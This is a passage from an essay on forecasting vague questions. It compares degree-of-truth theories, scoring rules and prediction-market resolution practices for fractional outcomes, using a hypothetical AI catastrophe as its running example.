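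Keefe's evidence is that people act on borderline cases in many different ways. A basketball coach who wants a tall player may well prefer the candidate who is more truly tall. But in an example Keefe adapts from Edgington, someone who wants coffee may have no tendency to reach for a drink on the border between coffee and tea, and may be no keener on one slightly closer to coffee. One could say that she really wants something that is definitely coffee, but Keefe answers that other patterns fit neither description. For example, someone may be fairly willing to accept the borderline cases closest to what she wanted but lose interest quickly towards the middle. And if the coach simply thinks "the taller the better", his beliefs about who is taller than whom explain his choice without using the vague word "tall".

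It is also hard to see how anyone could measure the degrees. Suppose we want to compare someone's belief that a ball is red with her belief that a rabbit is big. We would have to ask which she would take if she wanted a red ball and a big rabbit equally but could choose only between a borderline red ball and a borderline big rabbit. She might pick one arbitrarily, and then her choice would not be evidence of the degrees.

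Keefe does not think the formula is useful even as an ideal. It mixes subjective probabilities with objective degrees of truth, so it neither predicts behaviour nor belongs in a theory of meaning. She also does not think the total is a reliable guide to action, since the right action can depend on whether a total of 0.7 comes from ignorance or from vagueness. She does allow that the share of acceptable lines on which a statement is true may sometimes help to model beliefs. In a more recent paper, Keefe (2026) argues that the category of belief is itself vague.

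This is convincing as psychology, and it would explain why a forecaster might struggle to say how strongly she believes that 1,000 deaths are a catastrophe. But it doesn't settle what she should submit to a platform that accepts only a number. She could enter 0.049 because the rules reward an estimate of the final verdict, without claiming that the number measures a state of her mind.

### Williams on what an omniscient person would believe

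Williams asks what someone who knew everything should believe about a statement, and uses the answer to work out what the rest of us should believe. An omniscient person should believe a true statement to degree 1 and a false one to degree 0, which are also the numbers logicians use as truth values. Anyone who adds further truth statuses should specify how strongly she would believe statements that have them. Williams calls this degree of belief the "cognitive loading" of a status. The degrees of belief of a rational person who isn't omniscient are then averages of these values, weighted by probability as in the classical case. Smith's formula is one case of this.

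In the running example, much depends on the loading. According to every theory in the table, the statement "there was a catastrophe" is false in outcome A and true in outcome D.

| Status of the statement in B and C | Omniscient belief in B | Omniscient belief in C | Forecaster's belief today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Half true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| Both true and false | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
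| True to a degree | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.049 |

The forecasts again differ by up to a factor of ten. The first row also breaks the rule that beliefs in a statement and its negation add up to 1. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, the belief that there will be a catastrophe is 0.01 and the belief that there won't be is 0.90, which add up to only 0.91. A supervaluationist who uses this loading should still be certain that there either will or won't be a catastrophe, because that sentence is true wherever one draws the line.

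Some theories give no number. Williams mentions Tim Maudlin, whose middle status is supposed to give no guidance about what to believe. So a degree theorist has to do more than label outcome C with 0.7. She also has to claim that someone who knew everything should believe to degree 0.7 that C was a catastrophe, and the formula doesn't prove that claim. The claim also matters for Bob and Cam, since Williams's omniscient person would know the truth status of "Tek is tall" as well as Tek's height.

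Williams's method has a strange consequence for conditional forecasts, such as "if there is an AI catastrophe, how many people will it kill?" Ordinarily, to suppose that a statement is true, we discard the possibilities in which it is false and scale up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Williams suggests multiplying the probability of each possibility by the statement's degree of truth there, and then scaling up. If the forecaster supposes that there is a catastrophe, the probabilities of B, C and D become 0.018/0.049, 0.021/0.049 and 0.010/0.049, or about 0.37, 0.43 and 0.20. These are sensible figures for a conditional forecast. But her belief that there is a catastrophe, on the supposition that there is one, is only 0.37 × 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 1, or about 0.61. Williams calls this kind of result surprising, and warns that ideas that rely on conditional probability,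 such as statistical independence, need careful rethinking if truth has degrees.

### Bets that pay a fraction

People often measure degrees of belief by asking what someone would pay for a bet. Smith thinks nobody should make an ordinary bet on a vague statement, because the bet might never be decided. But in his 2014 paper he considers a bet that pays according to how true the statement is. In the running example, such a contract would pay nothing in outcome A, 30 cents in B, 70 cents in C and a dollar in D, for an expected payment of 4.9 cents.

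A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone who considers each of them fair. Suppose a forecaster believes to degree 0.049 that there will be a catastrophe and to degree 0.97 that there won't be, so she pays $1.019 for one contract on each answer. In outcome C, the first pays 70 cents and the second pays 30. The two payments add up to a dollar in every outcome, so she is certain to lose 1.9 cents.

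*A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris 2001) gives a general proof that covers such bets and applies it to several non-classical logics. As Williams describes the result, someone can make a Dutch book against a person exactly when that person's beliefs are not a weighted average of the possible truth values. The proof doesn't depend on how many truth values there are or on how "and" and "or" work, as long as every value lies between 0 and 1. *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls* (Bradley 2017) says more simply that a rational person's beliefs should be "in between" the possible truth values.

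Axioms let us recognise such averages without listing every possible outcome. Ordinary probability theory has a short list of them. Paris showed that a similar list works for Łukasiewicz's logic with finitely many truth values, and in 2006 Daniele Mundici extended this to the version that allows every number from 0 to 1 as a truth value. Smith's curve needs that full range, but his own logic leaves out the conditional that Williams says is crucial to these proofs.

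Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, considers logics in which the values of "A and B" and "A or B" always have the same sum as the values of A and B. In outcome C, "catastrophe" has the value 0.7 and "loss of control" has 0.6, which add up to 1.3. With the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", the compound statements have the values 0.6 and 0.7, which also add up to 1.3. The product conjunction and its corresponding "or" give 0.42 and 0.88, with the same total. So a buyer should pay the same total for contracts on the "and" and "or" statements as for separate contracts on "catastrophe" and "loss of control". If she would pay different totals, a trader can profit from the difference without having to forecast the outcome.

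These results assume that a borderline outcome pays its degree of truth. Williams calls the payment appropriate to a truth status its "pragmatic loading", and notes that it might differ from the cognitive loading. If the contract pays only when the statement is wholly true, the fair price falls from 4.9 cents to 1 cent. Under that rule, a forecaster who knows that C has happened, believes the statement to degree 0.7 and pays 70 cents is certain to lose it all, even though her belief matches the degree of truth. If the bookmaker instead cancels the bet and refunds the stake in outcomes B and C, the fair price is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 cents. Williams can imagine philosophers arguing that belief should determine the payment, or the reverse, and he leaves the question open.

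The argument also assumes that a person will buy or sell any contract at a price equal to her degree of belief. Real traders may want to be paid for taking risks, and may refuse bets they don't understand. *Nonclassical probability convex hulls and Dutch books* therefore separates the logical task of finding axioms for these averages from the task of showing that it is irrational to violate them.

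Someone also has to determine the payment. A bookmaker who published a curve beforehand can do this just by counting the dead. Keefe considers bets with partial winnings unworkable because there could be no settling on the outcome, and this objection does hold if the bookmaker instead has to discover how true it is that 1,000 deaths are a catastrophe.

But then we learn little about truth from the bets. Williams notes that the Dutch book result follows from an older argument by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti about expected values in general. It applies to any contract whose payment lies between 0 and 1, whether the payment depends on truth, harm or rainfall. A defender of bivalence, who thinks outcome C either was or wasn't a catastrophe, should still pay 4.9 cents for the contract, because that is the payment she expects.

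## Scoring a forecast when the outcome is a fraction

A platform that awards scores instead of money needs a formula that works like the contract. Someone who expects a verdict of 0.049 should get her best expected score by reporting 0.049. The standard scoring rules assume an outcome of 0 or 1, so the platform must decide how to score a forecast when the resolver announces 0.7. Let p be the forecast and t the fractional outcome the resolver announces.

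### Why 0.049 is the best report

The Brier score needs only a small change, because (p − t)² is defined for any t. If outcome C happens and the resolver announces 0.7, a forecast of 0.049 scores (0.049 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.424. The same forecast would have scored 0.904 if the question had resolved yes and 0.002 if it had resolved no.

Before the deadline she doesn't know t, but she has an expected value for it, m. Her error p − t is the sum of p − m and m − t. Squaring that sum gives (p − m)², (m − t)² and a cross term, 2(p − m)(m − t), which averages out to zero because t equals m on average. So

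expected score = (p − m)² + variance of t

The variance is the average of (m − t)². In the running example it is 0.0277, whatever she reports. She controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = m = 0.049.

The logarithmic score needs a different change, since it uses the probability of "the correct answer" and a verdict of 0.7 doesn't pick one out. The natural solution is to give her 70 per cent of the score for a yes and 30 per cent of the score for a no:

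t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

Averaging over the possible verdicts replaces t with m. The result, m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p), is the expected logarithmic score for a yes-or-no event with probability m, so the best report is again p = m. The same argument applies to every proper yes-or-no rule, which stays proper if the platform awards t times the yes score plus 1 − t times the no score.

The table shows the expected scores for several reports. The figures 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10 are the forecasts she would give if the resolver used a sharp line. Higher is better for the logarithmic score, and lower is better for the other two.

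| Report | (p − t)² | Logarithmic score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0301 | minus infinity | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.0292 | −0.2352 | 0.057 |
| 0.04 | 0.0278 | −0.1965 | 0.081 |
| 0.049 | 0.0277 | −0.1956 | 0.088 |
| 0.10 | 0.0303 | −0.2130 | 0.129 |

### Absolute differences reward a report of zero

The last column uses the absolute difference between p and t as the penalty. Reporting 0 gives her the lowest expected penalty, although this measure may look like the fairest of all because the penalty equals the size of the miss. Raising the forecast from 0 to 0.01 moves it away from the verdict in outcome A, which has a probability of 0.90, and towards the verdicts in the other three, which have a combined probability of 0.10. For any report up to 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.049 + 0.8p, so it is 0.039 higher if she reports honestly than if she reports 0.

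Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that squared error rewards people for reporting the mean of their distribution, while absolute error rewards them for reporting the median. In the running example, the median verdict is 0, so absolute error rewards reporting 0. Ordinary yes-or-no questions have the same problem. In an exercise from the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), the best report under absolute error is 1 if the event's probability is above a half and 0 if it is below.

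Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price shows how misleading absolute error can be. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day. Another, the "pessimist", said 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly better average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, although his average squared error was much worse, 7.61 against 5.07. Forecasts of AI catastrophes are at least as vulnerable, because the verdict will probably be 0 but may occasionally be large.

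Some researchers still use absolute differences with fractional targets. In machine learning, if seven out of ten human annotators apply a label to a text, the target for a model can be 0.7 instead of a yes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with such targets. Its organisers had used cross-entropy, which is the weighted logarithmic score with its sign reversed, but moved to absolute distance for two datasets after Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that cross-entropy had "counterintuitive properties". Absolute distance works well if the annotators' split is certain, but when it is uncertain, a system scores best on average by predicting the median split, which may differ from the expected one.

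Gneiting recommends that whoever asks for a forecast either disclose the scoring formula in advance or name the quantity they want. For a vague question, a platform should therefore ask for the expected verdict. If it asks for "the probability of a catastrophe", a careful forecaster might reasonably choose a cutoff for what counts as a catastrophe and report 0.04.

### A perfect forecast can still cost 0.25

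Cross-entropy has the odd property of penalizing even the best possible forecast when a question resolves at a fraction. If a question resolves at 0.5, a forecaster who said exactly 0.5 gets a logarithmic score of ln 0.5, a penalty of about 0.69, whereas she would get no penalty for saying 1 on a question that resolved yes.

The Brier score has a version that behaves in the same way. Instead of measuring the distance to t directly, the platform can weight the scores for yes and no, as the logarithmic rule does:

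t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = p² − 2tp + t = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The weighted version is the direct version plus t(1 − t). *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same two parts for an ordinary forecast. The first measures how far the report is from the event's probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The weighted version is therefore what her average score would be if the resolver tossed a coin that landed on yes with probability t. It is also her average score over the 100 acceptable lines for "catastrophe", 70 of which would give outcome C a yes.

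| Verdict, forecast perfectly | Direct Brier | Weighted Brier | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both Brier versions are proper, because t(1 − t) doesn't depend on p and so can't affect which report is best. Machine-learning researchers also use the direct version. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) calls it the Soft Brier Score, but sums the squared errors over all labels, which doubles the score when there are two labels.

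The logarithmic score also has a direct version, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithmic penalty minus the penalty for a perfect forecast, which depends only on t. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which compares image classifiers with human judgements, reports both measures and notes that they differ only by this term. A score can also include other terms that depend only on t. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) uses the reward 2tp − p², which equals t² minus the squared error (p − t)². A perfect forecast therefore earns t², which is highest when the question resolves yes.

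These rules share a form described by a theorem that Gneiting credits to the statistician Leonard Savage. Each rule is based on a curve that bends upwards, such as the graph of t². The penalty is the gap, measured at t, between the curve and the straight line that touches it at p. For the graph of t², that gap is (p − t)². Averaged over the possible verdicts, the gap is smallest when the line touches the curve at the expected verdict, because a line that touches the curve anywhere else is lower at the expected verdict. Apart from terms that depend only on t, every smooth rule that rewards forecasting the expected verdict has this form. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents it as a way to extend proper scoring rules beyond outcomes that either happen or don't.

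### Averages over different questions

The extra term affects comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions. Suppose Dana answers ten questions that all resolve at 0.5, Eli answers ten questions about fair coin tosses, and both say 0.5 every time. On the direct Brier score, Dana averages a perfect 0 and Eli averages 0.25. On the weighted version, both average 0.25, and on the logarithmic score both average −0.69.

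Which comparison is fairer depends on what a verdict of 0.5 means. If it fully describes a borderline case, as a degree theorist holds, Dana knew the answer to every question and Eli knew none, so there is reason to prefer the direct version, which seems right. If it stands in for a yes or no that nobody can work out, as an epistemicist holds, Dana knew no more than Eli did, which is a reason to prefer the weighted version, since it treats them alike.

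The direct version can also make a platform appear to improve. If the resolver draws a line at 1,000 deaths, an honest forecaster reports 0.04 and expects a Brier score of 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. If the resolver uses the curve, she reports 0.049 and expects a direct score of 0.0277, although she knows no more about AI. Her expected score on the weighted version is 0.0466. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) splits the direct score into parts, one of which depends only on how much the targets vary. For the yes answer alone, that part is 0.25 in a set with equal numbers of yes and no verdicts, and 0 in a set where every verdict is 0.5.

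This problem also arises with yes-or-no outcomes. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) uses a quadratic score equal to 1 minus the squared error. It points out that a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.75 on an event with a probability of 0.5 and 0.91 on an event with a probability of 0.1, so forecasters' average scores are comparable only if they answer the same questions.

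When forecasters answer the same questions, the difference between their scores is the same on both versions. If outcome C resolves at 0.7, forecasts of 0.049 and 0.01 score 0.424 and 0.476 on the direct version and 0.634 and 0.686 on the weighted one, a gap of 0.052 both times. Metaculus's Peer score would also remove the extra term, because it is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. If the only two forecasters had given 0.04 and 0.01, their logarithmic scores would be −2.27 and −3.23, and their Peer scores would be about +96 and −96.

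*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well AI systems forecast, has mixed whole and fractional targets on its leaderboard. Some of its questions came from prediction markets, and until a market question resolved, *ForecastBench* scored a system by the squared difference between its forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. Suppose the crowd and the system both say 0.3. The system scores 0 before the question resolves, then 0.49 if the event happens or 0.09 if it doesn't. If 0.3 is the right probability, its expected score after resolution is 0.21, which is t(1 − t) again. A system with a larger share of unresolved questions could therefore look better without forecasting better.

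According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the benchmark's current tournament ranking subtracts the market's squared error on each question. That makes comparisons fairer, but the published index still depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but their published index fell by 4.7 points over four months in 2026.

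### The price of a share that pays t

A market that pays t dollars on each "yes" share resembles an older contract from the Iowa political markets, which the economist Charles Manski describes as paying a dollar times a candidate's percentage of the vote. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, call these index contracts and interpret their price as the mean value the market assigns to the outcome. The price of a winner-take-all contract instead represents a probability.

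A risk-neutral trader cares only about her average profit, so she buys below 4.9 cents and sells above it. If she buys at 4 cents, she loses 4 cents in outcome A and gains 26, 66 or 96 cents in outcomes B, C and D. Her probability-weighted average profit is 0.9 cents. A "no" share pays 1 − t dollars and is worth 95.1 cents. If outcome C happens, the "yes" share should rise to 70 cents, so anyone who pays 80 cents because the event seemed clearly catastrophic will lose 10 cents.

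The share would be priced at 4.9 cents whether traders expected only clear cases, with a 4.9 per cent chance of an event like outcome D, or expected a 7 per cent chance of an event like outcome C. We can't tell which they expected from the price alone.

Real prices may also differ from the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice*, describe Manski's model of yes-or-no contracts, in which every trader risks exactly $100. At a price of 66.7 cents, a buyer can afford 150 contracts and a seller 300, so the market balances only if there are twice as many buyers as sellers. A third of traders' beliefs then fall below the price, which need not equal their average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the price does equal the average belief if traders have logarithmic utility, a particular attitude to risk, and their wealth is unrelated to their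 beliefs. Under most other assumptions they tried, the difference was small.

They also report a tendency to overprice unlikely events, which could easily affect a share worth 4.9 cents. Forgone interest, by contrast, lowers the price. A trader who could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere and must wait nine years to be paid should offer only about 3.4 cents.

### Paying early as the lower bound rises

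Traders might not have to wait that long if the quantity that determines the verdict can only grow. Once investigators have confirmed 30 deaths, the verdict on this curve must be at least 0.3, so the market can make sellers pay buyers 30 cents per share immediately. If the confirmed toll later reaches 1,000, sellers pay another 40 cents per share.

A platform can do something similar with logarithmic scores for a numeric question. The forecaster gave a probability of 0.10 to at least 30 deaths. When investigators confirm the thirtieth death, the platform can record ln 0.10 ≈ −2.30, which is now the best final score she can get. If the final toll is 1,000, she loses a further 1.20, because she gave that toll a probability of 0.3 given at least 30 deaths. Her total is ln 0.03 ≈ −3.51, the same as if the platform had waited for the final toll before scoring her.

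But a lower bound may never reach the true figure. Suppose everyone expects that in outcome C investigators will confirm only 300 of the 1,000 deaths. The share then pays 56 cents instead of 70, and its price today falls from 4.9 to 4.5 cents. Traders are now forecasting the number of deaths investigators will confirm, which is systematically lower than the number that will occur. They also have to guess how confident the investigators must be before a death counts.

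Resolving a question early can also distort scores. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. If the score covered only the days before an early yes, people could gain by predicting close to 100 per cent at the start and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore keeps the remaining days in the average and scores them as zero.

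The same thing would happen if a tournament awarded interim prizes only on questions where the lower bound had risen. In the running example, the question would count only after outcome B, C or D. Given that one of these has happened, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expected verdict is 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.49. A forecaster who wanted the interim prize would do best to report 0.49, ten times her honest forecast. The tournament could avoid this by scoring every question on a fixed date, including those with no deaths.

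Even without these problems, the early payments might not be worth the trouble. The guaranteed part is small when the possible range is wide, and by the time the range has narrowed, the question may be about to close. Lower bounds also don't help with vagueness, which remains even when investigators have counted every death.

### Forecasting the judge as well as the world

If the resolver applies a published curve exactly, the expected verdict equals the expected degree of truth, and the best report is 0.049. Otherwise, forecasters have to predict what she will do as well as what will happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that she follows the curve and a 20 per cent chance that she instead gives a true-or-false verdict with a cutoff at 1,000 deaths. The best report is then 0.8 × 0.049 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.0472.

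Witkowski and colleagues wanted to score forecasts before the outcome was known, so they replaced the outcome with a proxy, a number between 0 and 1 such as an adjusted average of other people's forecasts. They proved that the quadratic score remains strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the event's true probability, even if every individual value is wrong.

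This applies to degrees of truth if we treat the resolver's number as a proxy for the correct one. If 0.7 is correct for outcome C but she is equally likely to announce 0.6 or 0.8, the best report is still 0.049, although her inconsistency adds 0.01 to the expected squared error in that outcome. If she always announces 0.9, the best report rises to 0.055. If no degree is correct, as Smith's many acceptable curves suggest, her number can't be an unbiased estimate of the correct degree, but forecasters can still predict it.

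We therefore can't use a proper rule to check whether the resolver assigned t well. Suppose she resolves outcome C at 0.2 because the victims lived far away. A forecaster who knew about this habit and said 0.2 gets a perfect direct Brier score, while one who said 0.7 because he had read the published curve gets 0.25.

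## Partial resolution in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasters who have just lost have the most reason to want a resolver to change her number, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock heard from many of them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events over almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

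"Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who draw on many ideas and hedge their forecasts. Both groups had explanations for their failures. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three that Tetlock catalogued: the expert was wrong only about the timing, the event nearly happened, or bad luck prevented it.

### Credit for being almost right

Tetlock tested these excuses with "fuzzy-set adjustments", which moved the scored outcome part of the way towards the forecast when an expert claimed to have been almost right. An event that didn't happen could then count as more than 0. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that none of the adjustments Tetlock made to help the hedgehogs closed the gap between them and the foxes.

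Such credit may not be enough. Suppose a hedgehog gave an event a probability of 0.9, a fox gave it 0.4, and it didn't happen. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81 and 0.16. If the resolver agrees that the event almost happened and counts it as 0.3, the scores become 0.36 and 0.01. The hedgehog's score improves more, but the fox still wins, and would win with any credit below 0.65.

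In that example, both forecasters face the same adjusted outcome. Collins reports, however, that real experts commonly asked for leniency because their own forecasts had been near misses, but almost none asked for the same leniency towards other people. The subtitle of Tetlock's 1998 study of close-call defences describes this attitude, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right".

Giving experts partial credit when they claim a near miss rewards exaggeration. Suppose an expert gives an event a probability of 0.5 and knows that, if it doesn't happen, she can claim a near miss and have it count as 0.3. Her expected outcome is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so under a squared-error score her best report is 0.65. If events that barely happened also counted as only 0.7, her expected outcome would return to 0.5. But someone else would have to point out that the event barely happened, because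 she has no reason to do so.

It can also stop people from learning. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled political advisers of the 1980s who explained away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" because nobody had to change their mind, whatever happened.

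A near miss is also different from a borderline case. Suppose AI agents come within a minute of switching off a hospital's ventilators, and an engineer stops them before anyone is hurt. This event has a degree of 0 on the curve for "catastrophe". The narrow escape may suggest that a catastrophe was quite probable, but it doesn't make it partly true that one happened. The 0.7 for outcome C, by contrast, is a judgement about how well "catastrophe" fits 1,000 deaths that did happen. So even if truth has degrees, "it almost happened" is a poor reason to resolve a forecast to a fraction. Some of Tetlock's experts may have had real borderline cases to complain about, however, such as whether a government that gained two seats had "strengthened" its position.

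Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that "being right or wrong is a matter of degree". He is talking about the forecast, which he measures on a probability scale. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 60 per cent chance was less wrong than someone who gave it 95 per cent, although the outcome itself was binary.

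### How Manifold resolves at a percentage

Manifold lets the creator of a yes-or-no market resolve it at a percentage. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which dates from the site's early years, explains that each YES share then pays that percentage of M$1, one unit of the site's play money, and each NO share pays the rest. If a market resolves at 30 per cent, 100 YES shares pay M$30 and 100 NO shares pay M$70.

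Suppose one trader pays M$5 for 100 YES shares in a market on an AI catastrophe, another pays M$95 for 100 NO shares, and outcome C happens. Before fees, their profits depend on the resolution as follows.

| Resolution | Profit on YES shares | Profit on NO shares |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | M$95 | −M$95 |
| No | −M$5 | M$5 |
| 70 per cent | M$65 | −M$65 |
| N/A | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the creator's other option, an N/A resolution, which cancels every trade in the market, including those of people who have already sold. If the first trader had sold her shares for M$60 when the news broke, she would keep her M$55 profit under any of the other three resolutions but lose it under N/A, even though she correctly predicted that the price would rise.

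In the Manifold post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Reeves argues that creators should treat N/A as a last resort because it wastes the work of everyone who traded and, if traders think it at all likely, gives them less reason to make the price accurate. Reeves accepts that the value of the market in question lies in its price while it is open, which a later N/A doesn't erase, but thinks the precedent weakens later markets.

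He proposes instead that when something "kinda/partially/ambiguously" happened, the creator can decide that "this counts as 75% YES" and resolve the market at that figure. He calls this "pretty exquisitely fair" if 75 per cent best reflects what happened. He offers no theory of truth to support the method, and none is needed, because someone who believes that only harm has degrees could still accept 75 per cent as a fair division of the money, much as two people might split a disputed bill.

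Reeves still allows N/A in some cases. He excludes questions such as "Is Trump good?", which he says aren't really predictions. He also accepts N/A when the rules call for it in advance, or when a mistake in the rules makes every resolution unfair to somebody, for example because the creator changed the criteria after people had bet. That last exception matters for vague questions, because a surprise resolution of 75 per cent might also be unfair if the creator never mentioned percentages and traders expected a yes or a no.

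### Metaculus annuls the question

Metaculus, which awards scores instead of paying bets, lets its administrators resolve a yes-or-no question as yes, no, "Ambiguous" or "Annulled", but not as a fraction. It doesn't score forecasts on questions resolved as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". "Ambiguous" is for cases in which what happened is unclear, such as when news reports conflict. "Annulled", which the platform introduced in April 2023, is for cases in which the question is unclear even though what happened is known.

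The distinction between Ambiguous and Annulled questions is close to the one between ignorance and vagueness. If nobody could establish whether an AI system had caused the deaths in outcome C, the question would be Ambiguous. If everyone agreed about the deaths but the question didn't define "catastrophe", it would be Annulled. Metaculus would prefer to reject such a question before anyone forecasts on it. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in a published index of freedom.

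Metaculus defends annulment on grounds of fairness. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Two people who read the criteria carefully may reasonably reach different conclusions about what the question means, and resolving it yes or no would then give one of them a bad score through no fault of their own.

Partial resolution reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it. Suppose outcome C happens shortly before forecasting closes. One forecaster thinks that 1,000 deaths count as a catastrophe and forecasts 0.9, while another thinks they don't and forecasts 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81 if the question resolves yes, and 0.04 and 0.36 if it resolves at 0.7. The second forecaster still does much worse, even though both know the same facts. Annulling the question treats them equally, but it discards the scores of people who forecast the event well years earlier.

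If forecasters expect the administrators to annul the question in outcomes B and C, their best report falls from 0.049 to about 0.011, just as the fair price of a bet fell when the bookmaker refunded borderline outcomes. A reader who saw 0.011 might think the forecasters considered harm from AI very unlikely, even though they gave a 0.10 probability to an event that kills at least 30 people.

Reeves describes the same problem in markets. His example is a market on whether someone will be glad she bought Apple's virtual reality headset, which resolves N/A if a low market price persuades her not to buy it. A trader who thinks she would regret the purchase gains little by pushing the price down. If he succeeds, she doesn't buy the headset and he only gets his money back, but if he fails and she likes it, he loses. The market price therefore stays too high. Reeves suggests that N/A is safest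 when it is equally likely whatever the answer to the underlying question.

Sport provides cases closer to this standard. In the comments on the post, one trader describes a market on a baseball game between the Miami Marlins and a New York team. Bad weather delayed the game by a day, and he favours N/A because even a short delay may change the starting pitchers. He also says that bookmakers normally void bets on a horse that drops out before a race, since bettors want to know which horse is fastest. Such withdrawals have little to do with that question. But outcomes B and C are borderline because people died, so resolving them N/A leaves out much of what a reader wanted the forecast to cover.

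Metaculus is also concerned about questions that have a clear way to resolve yes but not no, so that realistically they can only resolve yes or be annulled. "Will a company secretly lose control of an AI system?" might be one, because nobody could show that it hadn't happened. Forecasters would then have a reason to predict nearly 100 per cent, since they would be scored only if the question resolved yes. Resolving it to a percentage wouldn't fix this either, because the difficulty is a lack of evidence rather than a borderline case.

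### A suit, a fisherman and the Senate

Polymarket has resolved some yes-or-no markets at a fraction, but it didn't do so in one of its best-known disputes. In 2025 it ran a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and some news outlets called the outfit a suit. After a dispute, the market resolved no.

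Anyone could look at the photographs, so more facts about his clothes would not have helped. The rules made the question partly about how credible news outlets described the clothes, but the outlets disagreed about the word for the same reason that traders did. Under Metaculus's definitions, the question was unclear even though reality was clear. Reeves's approach would have let the resolver settle at, say, 60 per cent, so that each YES share paid 60 cents. Unlike the official resolution of NO, that would have shown later readers that the case was close.

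The opposite problem arises when a precise rule gives an answer that misses the point of the question. After *Expert Political Judgment*, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a much larger forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that one question in the competition asked whether anyone would die in a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013. The organisers wanted questions like this to tell them about the risk of a military confrontation between China and its neighbours, but this one was decided when a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

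The stabbing clearly met the written criterion, since someone had died in a clash between people from two countries. If the resolver had counted it as 20 per cent of a military confrontation, she would have respected the purpose of the question but penalised everyone who had read the rule correctly. A percentage would have been fair only if the question had asked about "a military confrontation" and warned that it might resolve at a fraction.

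Forecasters have faced the same choice in US politics. One contest asked whether Democrats would have a majority in the Senate after the 2020 elections, and defined a majority as at least 51 seats. Democrats won 50 and gained control through the vice president's casting vote. Many people would informally call that a majority, but the rules again allowed only yes or no, and the question resolved no.

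Question writers can also prepare for such cases by specifying what happens in every situation they can think of, although the list gets long and still needs a rule for whatever they have missed. Alternatively, they can name outside judges or ask forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will decide. Metaculus uses named individuals or groups, called Resolution Councils, for questions it thinks may be among the most important 1 per cent on the platform. Judges can keep a verdict closer to the purpose of the question than a literal rule would. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well, and the judges still have to deal with the borderline case.

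### Why AI 2027 was not "65 per cent true"

A fraction in a report on past forecasts may measure the pace of events relative to the forecast, rather than a degree of truth or a verdict. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve from unreliable assistants to superhuman researchers within about three years. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's early predictions and estimated that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

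This number compares the actual rate of progress with the predicted rate. Suppose a test score rises from 40 to 80 in a year in the scenario, but only to 66 in reality. The gain is 26 points instead of 40, so the pace is 26/40 = 0.65. "The score will reach 80" is then false and "the score will reach 60" is true, so neither statement is borderline or true to degree 0.65.

A pace can also exceed 1, unlike a degree of truth. If the score rises to 92, the pace is 1.3. Averaging several such ratios loses even more information, because one measure at 1.3 and another that hasn't moved also average 0.65.

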